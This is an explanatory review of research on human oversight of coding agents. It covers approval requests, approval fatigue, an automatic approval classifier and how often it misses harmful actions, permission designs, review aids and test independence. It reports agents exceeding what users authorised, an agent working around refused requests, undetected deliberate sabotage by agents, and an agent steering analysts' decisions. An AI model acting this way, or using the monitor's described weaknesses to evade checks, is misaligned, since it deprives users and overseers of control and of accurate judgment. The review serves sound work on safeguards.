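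The scope of a refusal can also be unclear. One interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging, and after a while it stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with his refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose that interfaces let people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the developer refuses the package, for instance, the agent might write ten lines of validation itself or copy the package's code into the repository. If she objected to running unfamiliar code on her machine, only the first option is consistent with her decision, but the agent can't tell that from a bare "no".

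Sometimes the developer can express the scope as a result that must hold. She could write a test that calls `list_tasks(user, 50)` exactly as the export does, have the surrounding program reject any change that fails it, and set an enforced rule that stops the agent from editing the test. The agent could then make any change to the service file that kept this call working. She would need to remember the export only once, when writing the test.

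## Do people judge approval requests well?

When no rule already allows or forbids an agent's action, the program running the agent can stop and ask the user for approval. Claude Code originally did this before most file changes and shell commands, and users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic takes rates this high as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

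The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people judge requests well, because the 7% of requests that users refuse could include all of the harmful ones or none of them.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is slightly better evidence because it shows that they do object to some things. But a plan involves many choices of taste that a developer might want to change, and these are almost absent from a request to run the tests. Experiments with planted harmful requests are more informative.

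### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as approval requests repeat. Other security prompts had this problem long before coding agents did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which few phone users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, and people agreed to consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce attention to them. Reading each request takes time but helps only when something is wrong, and each harmless request is another time the user clicks "yes" with no bad result.

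Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous request among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which told them they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing dangerous. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

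The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because even testers who saw the command early approved it about five times in six. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than most developers. A developer whose own database is at risk might read approval requests more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most of them with an automatic check.

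### What people read, and what the requests leave out

Developers say they are more careful than the testers were. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept making similar requests. Another said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

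Many people check some approval requests more closely than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. About a third checked which file the request named. This approach is sensible as long as the request makes the danger clear.

Some also say they have firm limits. Nearly 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, where careful code reviewers were often lax about actions, some respondents often approved access to sensitive files without looking closely. The two surveys had different respondents, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but people may not keep to a limit they endorsed in a questionnaire when they face many requests in one day.

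Close reading also fails if the request leaves out what matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. The way users handled approval contributed to 105 of them:

- In 80 cases, actions had automatic approval, typically because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that lets the agent run everything without asking.
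- In 31 cases, the request was uninformative. (A report can fall into both groups.)

An uninformative request typically shows a command but not what the command will do to the user's files. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. Codex once displayed a dense one-line script that checked for a file, edited it and searched the result. A developer could read either request, or the one for the package install in the priority-filter task, with full attention and still not know what she was approving.

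The 290 reports can't show how often approval works, since hardly anyone posts online about a bad command they refused. They also don't show that users in the 80 automatic cases would have refused if the agent had asked. Model mistakes contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and weak protections in the surrounding program contributed in 218, so poor human review was rarely the only cause.

### Four versions of the same request

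Hossain and colleagues tested whether better requests lead to better decisions, focusing on actions that look harmless by themselves but complete something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, requests approval to send it to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the filename is unremarkable, so the request is a problem only because of the file's contents.

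Something similar could happen in the priority-filter task. Suppose the developer has said that customers' data must stay on her machine, but the agent copies some real tasks from the database into a test file. When it asks an hour later to upload its branch to a shared repository, the request looks like any other upload.

The researchers' answer is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen with four parts:

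1. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
2. It shows the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient.
3. It states the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
4. It links that statement to the recorded events behind it, which the user can open.

A monitoring program supplies the facts by tracking which files the agent used to make other files, rather than relying on the agent's own account. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the person still has to judge that.

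Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The tasks involved email and calendars, documents, and purchasing, so the results apply to coding only by analogy. Each participant used one of four interfaces, so 20 people made 240 decisions with each interface.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
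|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the original restriction and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log but organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the short description. That is a large drop for a study of this size, although Hossain and colleagues don't report an interval for it.

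The benefit of organising the facts is much less certain. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers didn't publish their analysis plan before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory. The evidence for a gain in speed is slightly stronger, though its interval comes close to zero.

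Both detailed interfaces were also more tiring than the short description. The average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 27.3 with the description, 44.3 with the log and 43.0 with the ledger. Participants' confidence matched the facts best with the ledger (a Brier score of 0.143, compared with 0.210 for the description).

The ledger did not help with the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files.

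The participants also saw only correct statements, but a real monitor would make mistakes. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence for six. A confident but incomplete summary could reassure a reviewer, as the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study may have done. The researchers recommend testing this with deliberately wrong summaries.

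### The same error rates when harm is rare

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, a much higher share than we would expect from a coding agent in practice, so the next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 requests of which 10 are harmful. The reading time is the median time per request multiplied by 1,000, so it is a rough estimate.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved, of 10 | Legitimate requests refused, of 990 | Overall approval rate | Reading time |
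|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 5.5 | 83 | 91% | 4.5 hours |
| Exact details | 4.3 | 99 | 90% | 6.5 hours |
| Log | 3.3 | 124 | 87% | 10.7 hours |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 85% | 9.2 hours |

With the short description, people would approve 91% of all requests, close to Anthropic's 93%, including more than half of the harmful ones. With any of the four interfaces, about 19 of every 20 refusals would block a legitimate request.

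Moving from the short description to the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions, but it would also cause 58 more needless refusals and take almost five more hours of reading. The change could be worthwhile if the three actions leak customers' data, but not if they are edits that version control can reverse.

Real behaviour would probably differ from these figures, because people who see a harmful request every other time learn to expect one. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, they would probably refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single planted command, caught 13.6% of them, while Hossain and colleagues' participants caught 45% of harmful requests even with the short description. This gap fits the rarity explanation, but the people and tasks also differed, so rarity may not be the reason.

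### Making "always allow" narrower

An agent can make fewer requests if one approval covers several similar actions. Most interfaces have a button for this, labelled "always allow" or "don't ask again", but the permission is often far broader than the user intends. In Zhong and colleagues' example, when Codex displayed the one-line script, the user could choose to stop seeing requests for the editing command it used. That command could then edit any other file without the user's approval. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules, for example, allowed every Python command, which in practice allows almost anything.

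Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose a narrower version called ConLeash. It covers tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. ConLeash describes every tool call by four properties: the data it takes in, where the output goes, how sensitive the data are, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. Each approval request offers narrower and broader permissions, such as access to one file or the whole folder. A later call runs without a new request only if it stays within the approved limits on all four properties.

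Suppose the developer lets the agent read anything in the test folder. That permission covers opening another test file. It doesn't cover deleting a test file, because the effect is different, or reading a password file elsewhere, because the location is different. If she had clicked "always allow" for a general file tool, all three actions would run.

Sixteen people used ConLeash for some tasks and ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons for others. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a new request because earlier approvals covered them. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash.

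The study shows that people will take a narrow permission if an interface offers one. It is weaker evidence that they make better decisions, because Li and colleagues report which options people chose, not how many harmful calls they refused. ConLeash also relies on a language model for part of its description of each call, and a wrong description can cause it to skip a needed approval request or make a needless one. ConLeash can't yet express limits such as "allow for today".

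### Approving exactly what will run

For an action that is rare and hard to undo, the developer may not want to grant a reusable permission. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) borrows an idea from European payment rules, which require the confirmation code for an online payment to be tied to the amount and recipient the person saw. Changing either makes the code invalid. Similarly, an approval given to an agent should cover one exact action, expire after a single use and become invalid if any detail changes. The agent also shouldn't be able to produce the approval itself.

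The text that the person reads matters just as much. If the agent writes the description, the user may approve something that doesn't match the action. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that generates the text from the action itself and puts any explanation from the agent in a separate, labelled box. They tested it with 15 language models as approvers, which caught 30% of harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the system's. With the system's description, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. No people took part, so these rates don't measure how often a person would catch the same requests.

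Seeing the exact command may not tell a developer what it will do. If she approves `python3 setup.py`, the program can guarantee that no other command runs in its place, but she still doesn't know what is in the script.

Zhong and colleagues avoid some of these requests by making actions reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command. It requests approval before the agent opens sensitive files, since a leak can't be undone. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. The user reviews the changes once, at the end, when she can see the effects of the commands as well as the commands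 themselves, but she still has to notice a bad change in the list.

### How auto mode decides

A more drastic way to reduce requests is to let a second model answer most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this option as a preview in March and made it available to all users in July. According to the company's engineering account, it handles a proposed action as follows:

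1. If the action only reads or searches files, or matches a narrow rule the user has set, it runs at once. Auto mode ignores user rules that are broad enough to allow any code.
2. If the action edits a file inside the project, it also runs at once, because the developer can review the edit through version control.
3. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block them. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If that answer is "block", it reasons through the case before deciding.
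4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns why and has to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's commentary or tool results. The agent's commentary therefore can't persuade it to allow a bad action, and hostile text in a file doesn't reach it directly. The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, not just whether the action would help with the task. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

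In the priority-filter task, the change to `list_tasks` would run without a check because it is an edit inside the project. Installing a package the project doesn't already list would go to the classifier.

Anthropic published error rates for both stages:

| Test set | Error | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
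| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the harmful actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work but also the least precise, because it is based on only 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action.

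These figures describe an early version. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes.

If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, Anthropic's product would, at the published rates, allow about two harmful actions and block about four legitimate ones. People using the ledger would allow about as many harmful actions but refuse 140 legitimate ones. The comparison is loose because the tests used different kinds of action and Anthropic assessed its own product.

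### Did the classifier do better than people?

Auto mode did far better than Anthropic's 1,053 testers on the commands they saw. It blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. But the testers were reading every request, and a developer who sees only a few doubtful ones might catch more of what auto mode misses.

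Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model rate the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode's would look lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if it prevented no harm. Users may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

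Li and colleagues report a much less favourable result. They replayed 50 real sessions containing 291 points at which the agent went beyond what the user had previously approved. In one case, the agent had permission to work on one project and deleted a folder in another. Auto mode stopped six of the 291, while ConLeash, which the team built to detect such cases, detected 278. The test therefore suits ConLeash, and going beyond an earlier approval isn't always harmful. The team also says that auto mode serves a different purpose, because it looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. Still, the result shows that a low error rate on one kind of mistake doesn't imply a low error rate on another.

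### Should a model approve most requests?

Claude Code now automates approval by default. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onwards unless the user changes the setting. GitHub made a similar feature, assisted permissions, generally available for Copilot on 26 October 2026. According to *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026), a model approves clearly safe requests and passes the rest to the user. GitHub has published neither the rules the model follows nor its error rate, so developers can't judge how often it approves unsafe requests.

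The argument for automatic approval is that it saves people's attention for the requests that need it. Suppose a filter approves 950 of 1,000 requests and sends the developer the other 50, which include eight of the ten harmful ones. She has a twentieth as many requests to read, and about one in six is harmful instead of one in a hundred. If she refused just two of those eight, she would stop 20% of all the harmful requests, more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught.

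But two harmful actions run without her seeing them, so she can stop eight at most. A developer who would have caught nine of the ten by reading everything is now worse off. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with auto mode, which it calls a large improvement for people who had turned approval off but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action. It advises against replacing careful review of high-stakes systems with auto mode.

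How much attention the filter saves also depends on how it handles doubtful requests. GitHub's feature sends them to the user. Auto mode usually lets the agent try another route, which interrupts the user less, but the user may never learn that the agent attempted something dangerous.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people must remain part of these decisions because users' instructions are imprecise, only the user knows some of the relevant facts, and an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it. In their April 2026 survey, 15 of 21 agent products requested approval during a run, and none relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. Auto mode's classifier now makes a very similar judgment by default.

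Their strongest point is about missing facts, since a classifier given only the developer's messages and the agent's actions has no information about her nightly export. But she probably wouldn't think of the export either when asked to approve a routine edit to the service file. This is a reason to ask her fewer and better questions instead of having her approve every command.

Claude Code lets developers combine the two approaches. No mode automatically approves an action that matches an explicit "ask" rule, and a "deny" rule blocks matching actions in every mode. The developer could leave auto mode on and set an "ask" rule for package installs. The request for the validation package might then be the only one she sees that afternoon.

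## What helps a developer check the finished code?

Auto mode lets an agent edit project files without approval because the developer can review the edits afterwards. In the priority-filter task, that review is probably her last chance to notice the change to `list_tasks` before the nightly export breaks.

### Why an agent's code is hard to review

A developer who writes a function knows why it takes those arguments and which alternatives she rejected. If an agent wrote it, she has to work this out from the code. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that programmers build a theory of a program by working on it. People who accept code without tracing how it works miss much of that learning.

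The diff also lists changes file by file, so the developer has to work out how the new argument in the service file relates to the handler and the tests. If she then asks the agent to restore the old arguments, it may edit all three files again, and she has to repeat the review.

Records of real reviews only partly confirm that agents' code is harder to check. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) were merged faster on average than people's, even though pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused, but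 less careful review could also explain the faster merging.

Often no person comments on an agent's pull request. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of the agents' pull requests with a recorded review had reviews only from AI agents, and 8% had reviews only from people. Some people may have read the code without commenting.

### Do people read AI-written code more carefully?

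People look longer at code they believe an AI wrote. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 software practitioners review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but some passages had a label saying that an AI tool had generated them, along with the prompt. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

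The label made little difference on short, simple passages. On a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, it added 5 seconds, and on a complex 25-line passage it added 15 seconds (60%). Participants' eyes jumped the same distance between points with or without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

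That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. People who look at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it, and the paper cites a study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer tended to find more bugs. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them. Fourteen participants also said they used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth to check the code against it, so the extra time may not come only from distrust of AI.

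Developers also seem poor at noticing deliberate sabotage by an agent. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of the more than 100 participants failed to detect it.

### A map of what a change affects

A diff doesn't show which other parts of the program depend on the changed lines. Vibe-GUIDE tries to show this with a graph of the project, displayed beside the chat panel in a code editor. It works as follows:

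1. A language model reads the project and divides it into modules according to what the software does, not how its folders are arranged. It aims for no more than eight. Each module is a card, and labelled arrows such as "feeds into" connect the cards.
2. While the agent works, the modules whose files it is reading or editing blink.
3. When the agent finishes, the changed modules stay highlighted until the developer's next request. A separate list records which modules and arrows the agent added, changed or removed.
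4. The model updates the graph from the new code, keeping the unaffected parts as stable as it can.

The developer can click a module to see its features, or an arrow to read how that connection works in the code. She can also ask a question and get a numbered reading path through the graph, or request a change directly from a module.

After the priority-filter run, the module for fetching tasks would be highlighted. The nightly export is in another repository, so it wouldn't appear. If it were in the same project, an arrow should connect it to that module, and the developer could follow the arrow to the broken call. Even then, the model infers the arrows and could miss one.

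Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 developers to use either Vibe-GUIDE or the same tool without the graph. The developers were 20 to 30 years old, and all but one used AI coding tools several times a day. Each had an agent extend Python-Markdown, a program that converts formatted text into web pages, in three 15-minute tasks that built on each other. They then took a test on the project, during which they could look through the interface but not instruct the agent.

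| Median result | With the graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features the agent had built (0–16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Understanding of a feature they hadn't changed (0–5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Points for how parts of the program relate (0–18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Points for exact locations in the code (0–5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Time on the first task | 10.1 min | 9.5 min |
| Time on the second task | 10.3 min | 14.5 min |
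| Time on the third task | 9.6 min | 11.9 min |
| Mental demand (0–6) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Effort (0–6) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Frustration (0–6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trust in the agent (4–20) | 17 | 18 |

Neither group understood the new code well. The median participant scored little more than a third of the available points on features that the agent had just built at their request.

People with the graph seemed to know more about how the parts fit together and less about where the code was. That would help a reviewer on balance, because it's easier to search for a location than for a dependency she has forgotten. But each group had only eight people, so chance could explain both differences. An AI model scored the answers, and no independent human rated them.

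The groups differed most clearly in how their pace changed after the first task. People without the graph took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on later tasks than on the first, while people with it took 0.4 minutes longer. Chou and colleagues suggest that the graph helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next, but they did not specify this comparison in advance. The graph group also sent only about two requests per task, so much of the time may have been the agent's working time.

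The differences in workload were small. The graph group found the work slightly more mentally demanding but reported less effort. They also rated their own performance worse (3.5 versus 1.0, where 0 is perfect and 6 is failure), although everyone completed every task.

The study did not measure whether the graph helps people find errors, and correctness could not be compared because every attempt passed its tests. Based on the logs, participants appear to have checked the code fairly lightly. The graph showed which modules a change had affected on 19 occasions, and in nine of these, participants looked into one of the modules before making their next request. All eight participants admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. To verify changes, some wanted tests that the agent couldn't see, or diffs, but the graph provided neither.

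### Smaller changes

A simpler aid is to split a large change into parts that each do one thing. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018). They had 28 professional developers and students review a new feature and a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, in a small Java game. Half the participants got both changes in one pull request, and half got them in separate pull requests.

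Reviewers of the split version reported fewer false problems and looked up more of the surrounding code. But they didn't find more defects or better understand the reasons for the changes, possibly because splitting a change leaves just as much code to read. The experiment used a human-written program of about 3,000 lines, so the effect could be different for a long agent run.

Splitting the work might still help with the priority filter. If the agent submitted "Change the arguments of `list_tasks`" separately, the developer could hardly miss that change. She could also send the filter back for corrections without rereading the argument change, as long as the agent didn't modify it.

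### Diffs annotated with intent

Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants used the prompt as a statement of what the code should do. Meta has built a more elaborate version of this idea, called ARCTIC, which Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe. It adds three kinds of annotation to a diff:

- **Intent.** A model infers what the developer wanted from her conversation with the agent, the plan and linked documents, without seeing the changed code.
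- **Drift.** A model describes the diff in words without seeing the conversation. Another step compares this description with the intent and scores the mismatch from 0 to 100, counting unmet goals and risky changes that nobody requested.
- **Spotlight.** A model selects the few parts of the diff that most need a person's attention and explains why.

Withholding the conversation from the model that describes the diff is a sensible precaution, because the description then can't simply repeat the agent's claims. For the priority filter, the description might include "adds a required argument to `list_tasks`", which isn't in the request. The drift score would rise only if the model identified that change as risky.

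Meta's engineers approved 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated. The evidence on drift is weaker. Authors who saw the drift score reduced it by 5.8 points more between one version of a diff and the next than authors who didn't. But those who saw it had chosen to use the interface that displayed it, and a second statistical test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). The result also doesn't show that the code had fewer defects, because the outcome measured was the drift score itself.

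Spotlight missed most defects. At least one of its top five findings was in the right place in only 9.8% of 208 diffs with known problems, though this was better than the 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. The published scores imply that Spotlight commented on about 38% of the diffs without a known problem, compared with 5% for the existing reviewer. A developer who read only the highlighted parts would miss many defects and still get many false alarms.

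Meta nevertheless uses these signals to let some authors merge their changes without prior review by a colleague. The company has attributed no defects to those changes so far, but it reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Reversals are rare in both groups, so the difference may be due to chance.

No completed randomised experiment seems to have tested whether annotated diffs help people find an agent's errors. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned randomised experiment in which developers will see the diff alone or with the prompt, a short rationale or the full session record. The experiment will measure the defects they find, their false alarms and the time they take.

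### Tests as evidence

Developers often use passing tests as a shortcut for checking code, but an agent can make the same mistake in both its code and its tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a Java program that should treat two kinds of text object as equal if their contents match. The faulty version returned "false" for such a pair. A model's test required "false" when generated from the faulty code and "true" when generated from the correct code.

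Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much faulty code in a conversation affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty solutions that five AI models had written for programming exercises, leaving out those with the most obvious faults. Each model then wrote tests either by continuing a conversation that already contained the faulty code or by starting a new one with only the task description.

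The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them after the code, and 25% when it wrote them independently. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more faults with fewer tests when it wrote them from the descriptions alone. It wrote 4,374 tests that way, compared with 7,789 when it saw the code and had to question its own first set of tests. Tests written either way ran over 95% of the lines of code on average, so high coverage is little evidence that the tests expect the right results.

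A developer can get this benefit by having a fresh session write tests from the request before anyone writes the code. But even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults. The study used short exercises, fairly small models and faults chosen to be hard to find, so the exact rates probably don't apply to everyday work. Independent tests also can't cover requirements the request leaves out, such as keeping existing calls to `list_tasks` working.

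### AI reviewers

A second model can review the diff before the developer reads it. In the main experiment on how this affects human reviewers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-generated review. They considered most of its points valid. The AI review increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and they tended to focus on the places it mentioned.

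Models have improved since 2024, and a current one might point out more of the serious problems. However, its comments could still draw the developer's attention away from code containing a problem it missed. No newer experiment of this kind with human reviewers seems to exist.

AI reviewers may also comment on the wrong things. At Meta, Maddila and colleagues found that 31% of AI review comments concerned best practices, compared with 7% of human comments, and only 2% concerned security, compared with 19% of human comments. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the human sample contained only comments that had led to a code change, while the AI sample included comments that developers had ignored.

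A reviewing model can miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code, as a test-writing model can. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge the bug required and which family of models did the review. For a function that used the wrong method to estimate values between known points, all five reviews missed the bug, raised a different concern and declared the code correct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that AI judges tended to overrate the correctness of AI-written code and underrate that of human-written code.

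The timing of the AI review may matter too. In a field experiment at the company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared an assistant that presented its review at the start with one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that they found more defects that way. Reading the diff before the AI's comments might prevent the narrowing of attention seen in the 2024 experiment, but neither study tested this.

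### Judging only what is visible

A developer who can't read all the code may run the program and tell the agent what looks wrong. In a workshop paper, *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) tested this with an agent that wrote code to build a 3D scene of a house, trees and cars. A person looked only at the finished picture and commented on it. They ran the agent ten times at each of three levels of detail in its instructions, and none of the 30 runs produced a fully correct scene.

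In the clearest example, the agent's code checked whether each new object would collide with anything already in the scene. The check included the ground, so every tree and car counted as a collision and the program timed out before placing any. The person saw only that objects were missing, and said so. The agent then rewrote the placement code and left the house out of the check, so objects overlapped. When the person pointed out the overlap, the agent put everything back into the check, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

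Wang and Wang then added one instruction about the code, to exclude the ground from collision checks. In each of three new tests, the agent reached a correct scene within three rounds. The agent could evidently write the code once it was given the cause of the error, which comments on the picture had not identified.

The study had one evaluator, one task and one family of models. The earlier groups also stopped after two rounds, so the extra round may explain some of the improvement. Because the researchers supplied the diagnosis, the result doesn't show that an ordinary user would have found it by looking at the code.

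Still, the same problem could easily occur with the nightly export. "The export is empty" is accurate, but the cause could be an expired password, a lost database connection or the new argument in `list_tasks`. An agent that guesses wrong might try to fix the export by removing a filter the export needs. Wang and Wang suggest showing people some of what happened while the program ran, such as timeouts, without making them read all the code. For the export, the single line "0 tasks found with priority 50" would probably be enough.

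## How does supervising agents affect confidence, speed and code quality?

Besides catching mistakes in individual diffs, a developer who supervises agents for months needs to know whether her confidence in the code is justified, whether she gets more done, and whether the software is any good. Most research on these questions compares people working with and without AI. That comparison changes the model, the interface and the division of work at once, so it can't show what the interface contributed. To isolate the interface's effect, researchers have to keep the agent the same and change only what the person sees, which few have done with coding agents.

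### Confidence in the result

Perry and colleagues (2023) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants did security-related programming tasks, some with an assistant built on an early version of Codex and others without one. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts did better. The model is obsolete and the assistant wasn't an agent, so the experiment is poor evidence about the security of code that agents write today. The mismatch between confidence and quality is harder to dismiss, because people have less reason to doubt code that looks better.

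Unlike security flaws, many software decisions have no right answer. For example, the task service could let clients filter by one priority or several. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people commonly assume experts still make such decisions themselves when they hand work to an agent. The company's researchers tested that assumption with data analysts, not software developers.

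In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another) use Claude Code to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms worked and recommend whether to extend or end it. The analysts made four decisions along the way, including how to measure productivity and which farms to count. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for its option but, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

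They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would be chance. The researchers had registered four effects in advance:

| What the agent's preference might change | Size of the effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen in the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether analysts abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| The final policy recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
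| Whether the recommendation conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued its case. Mediafax reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

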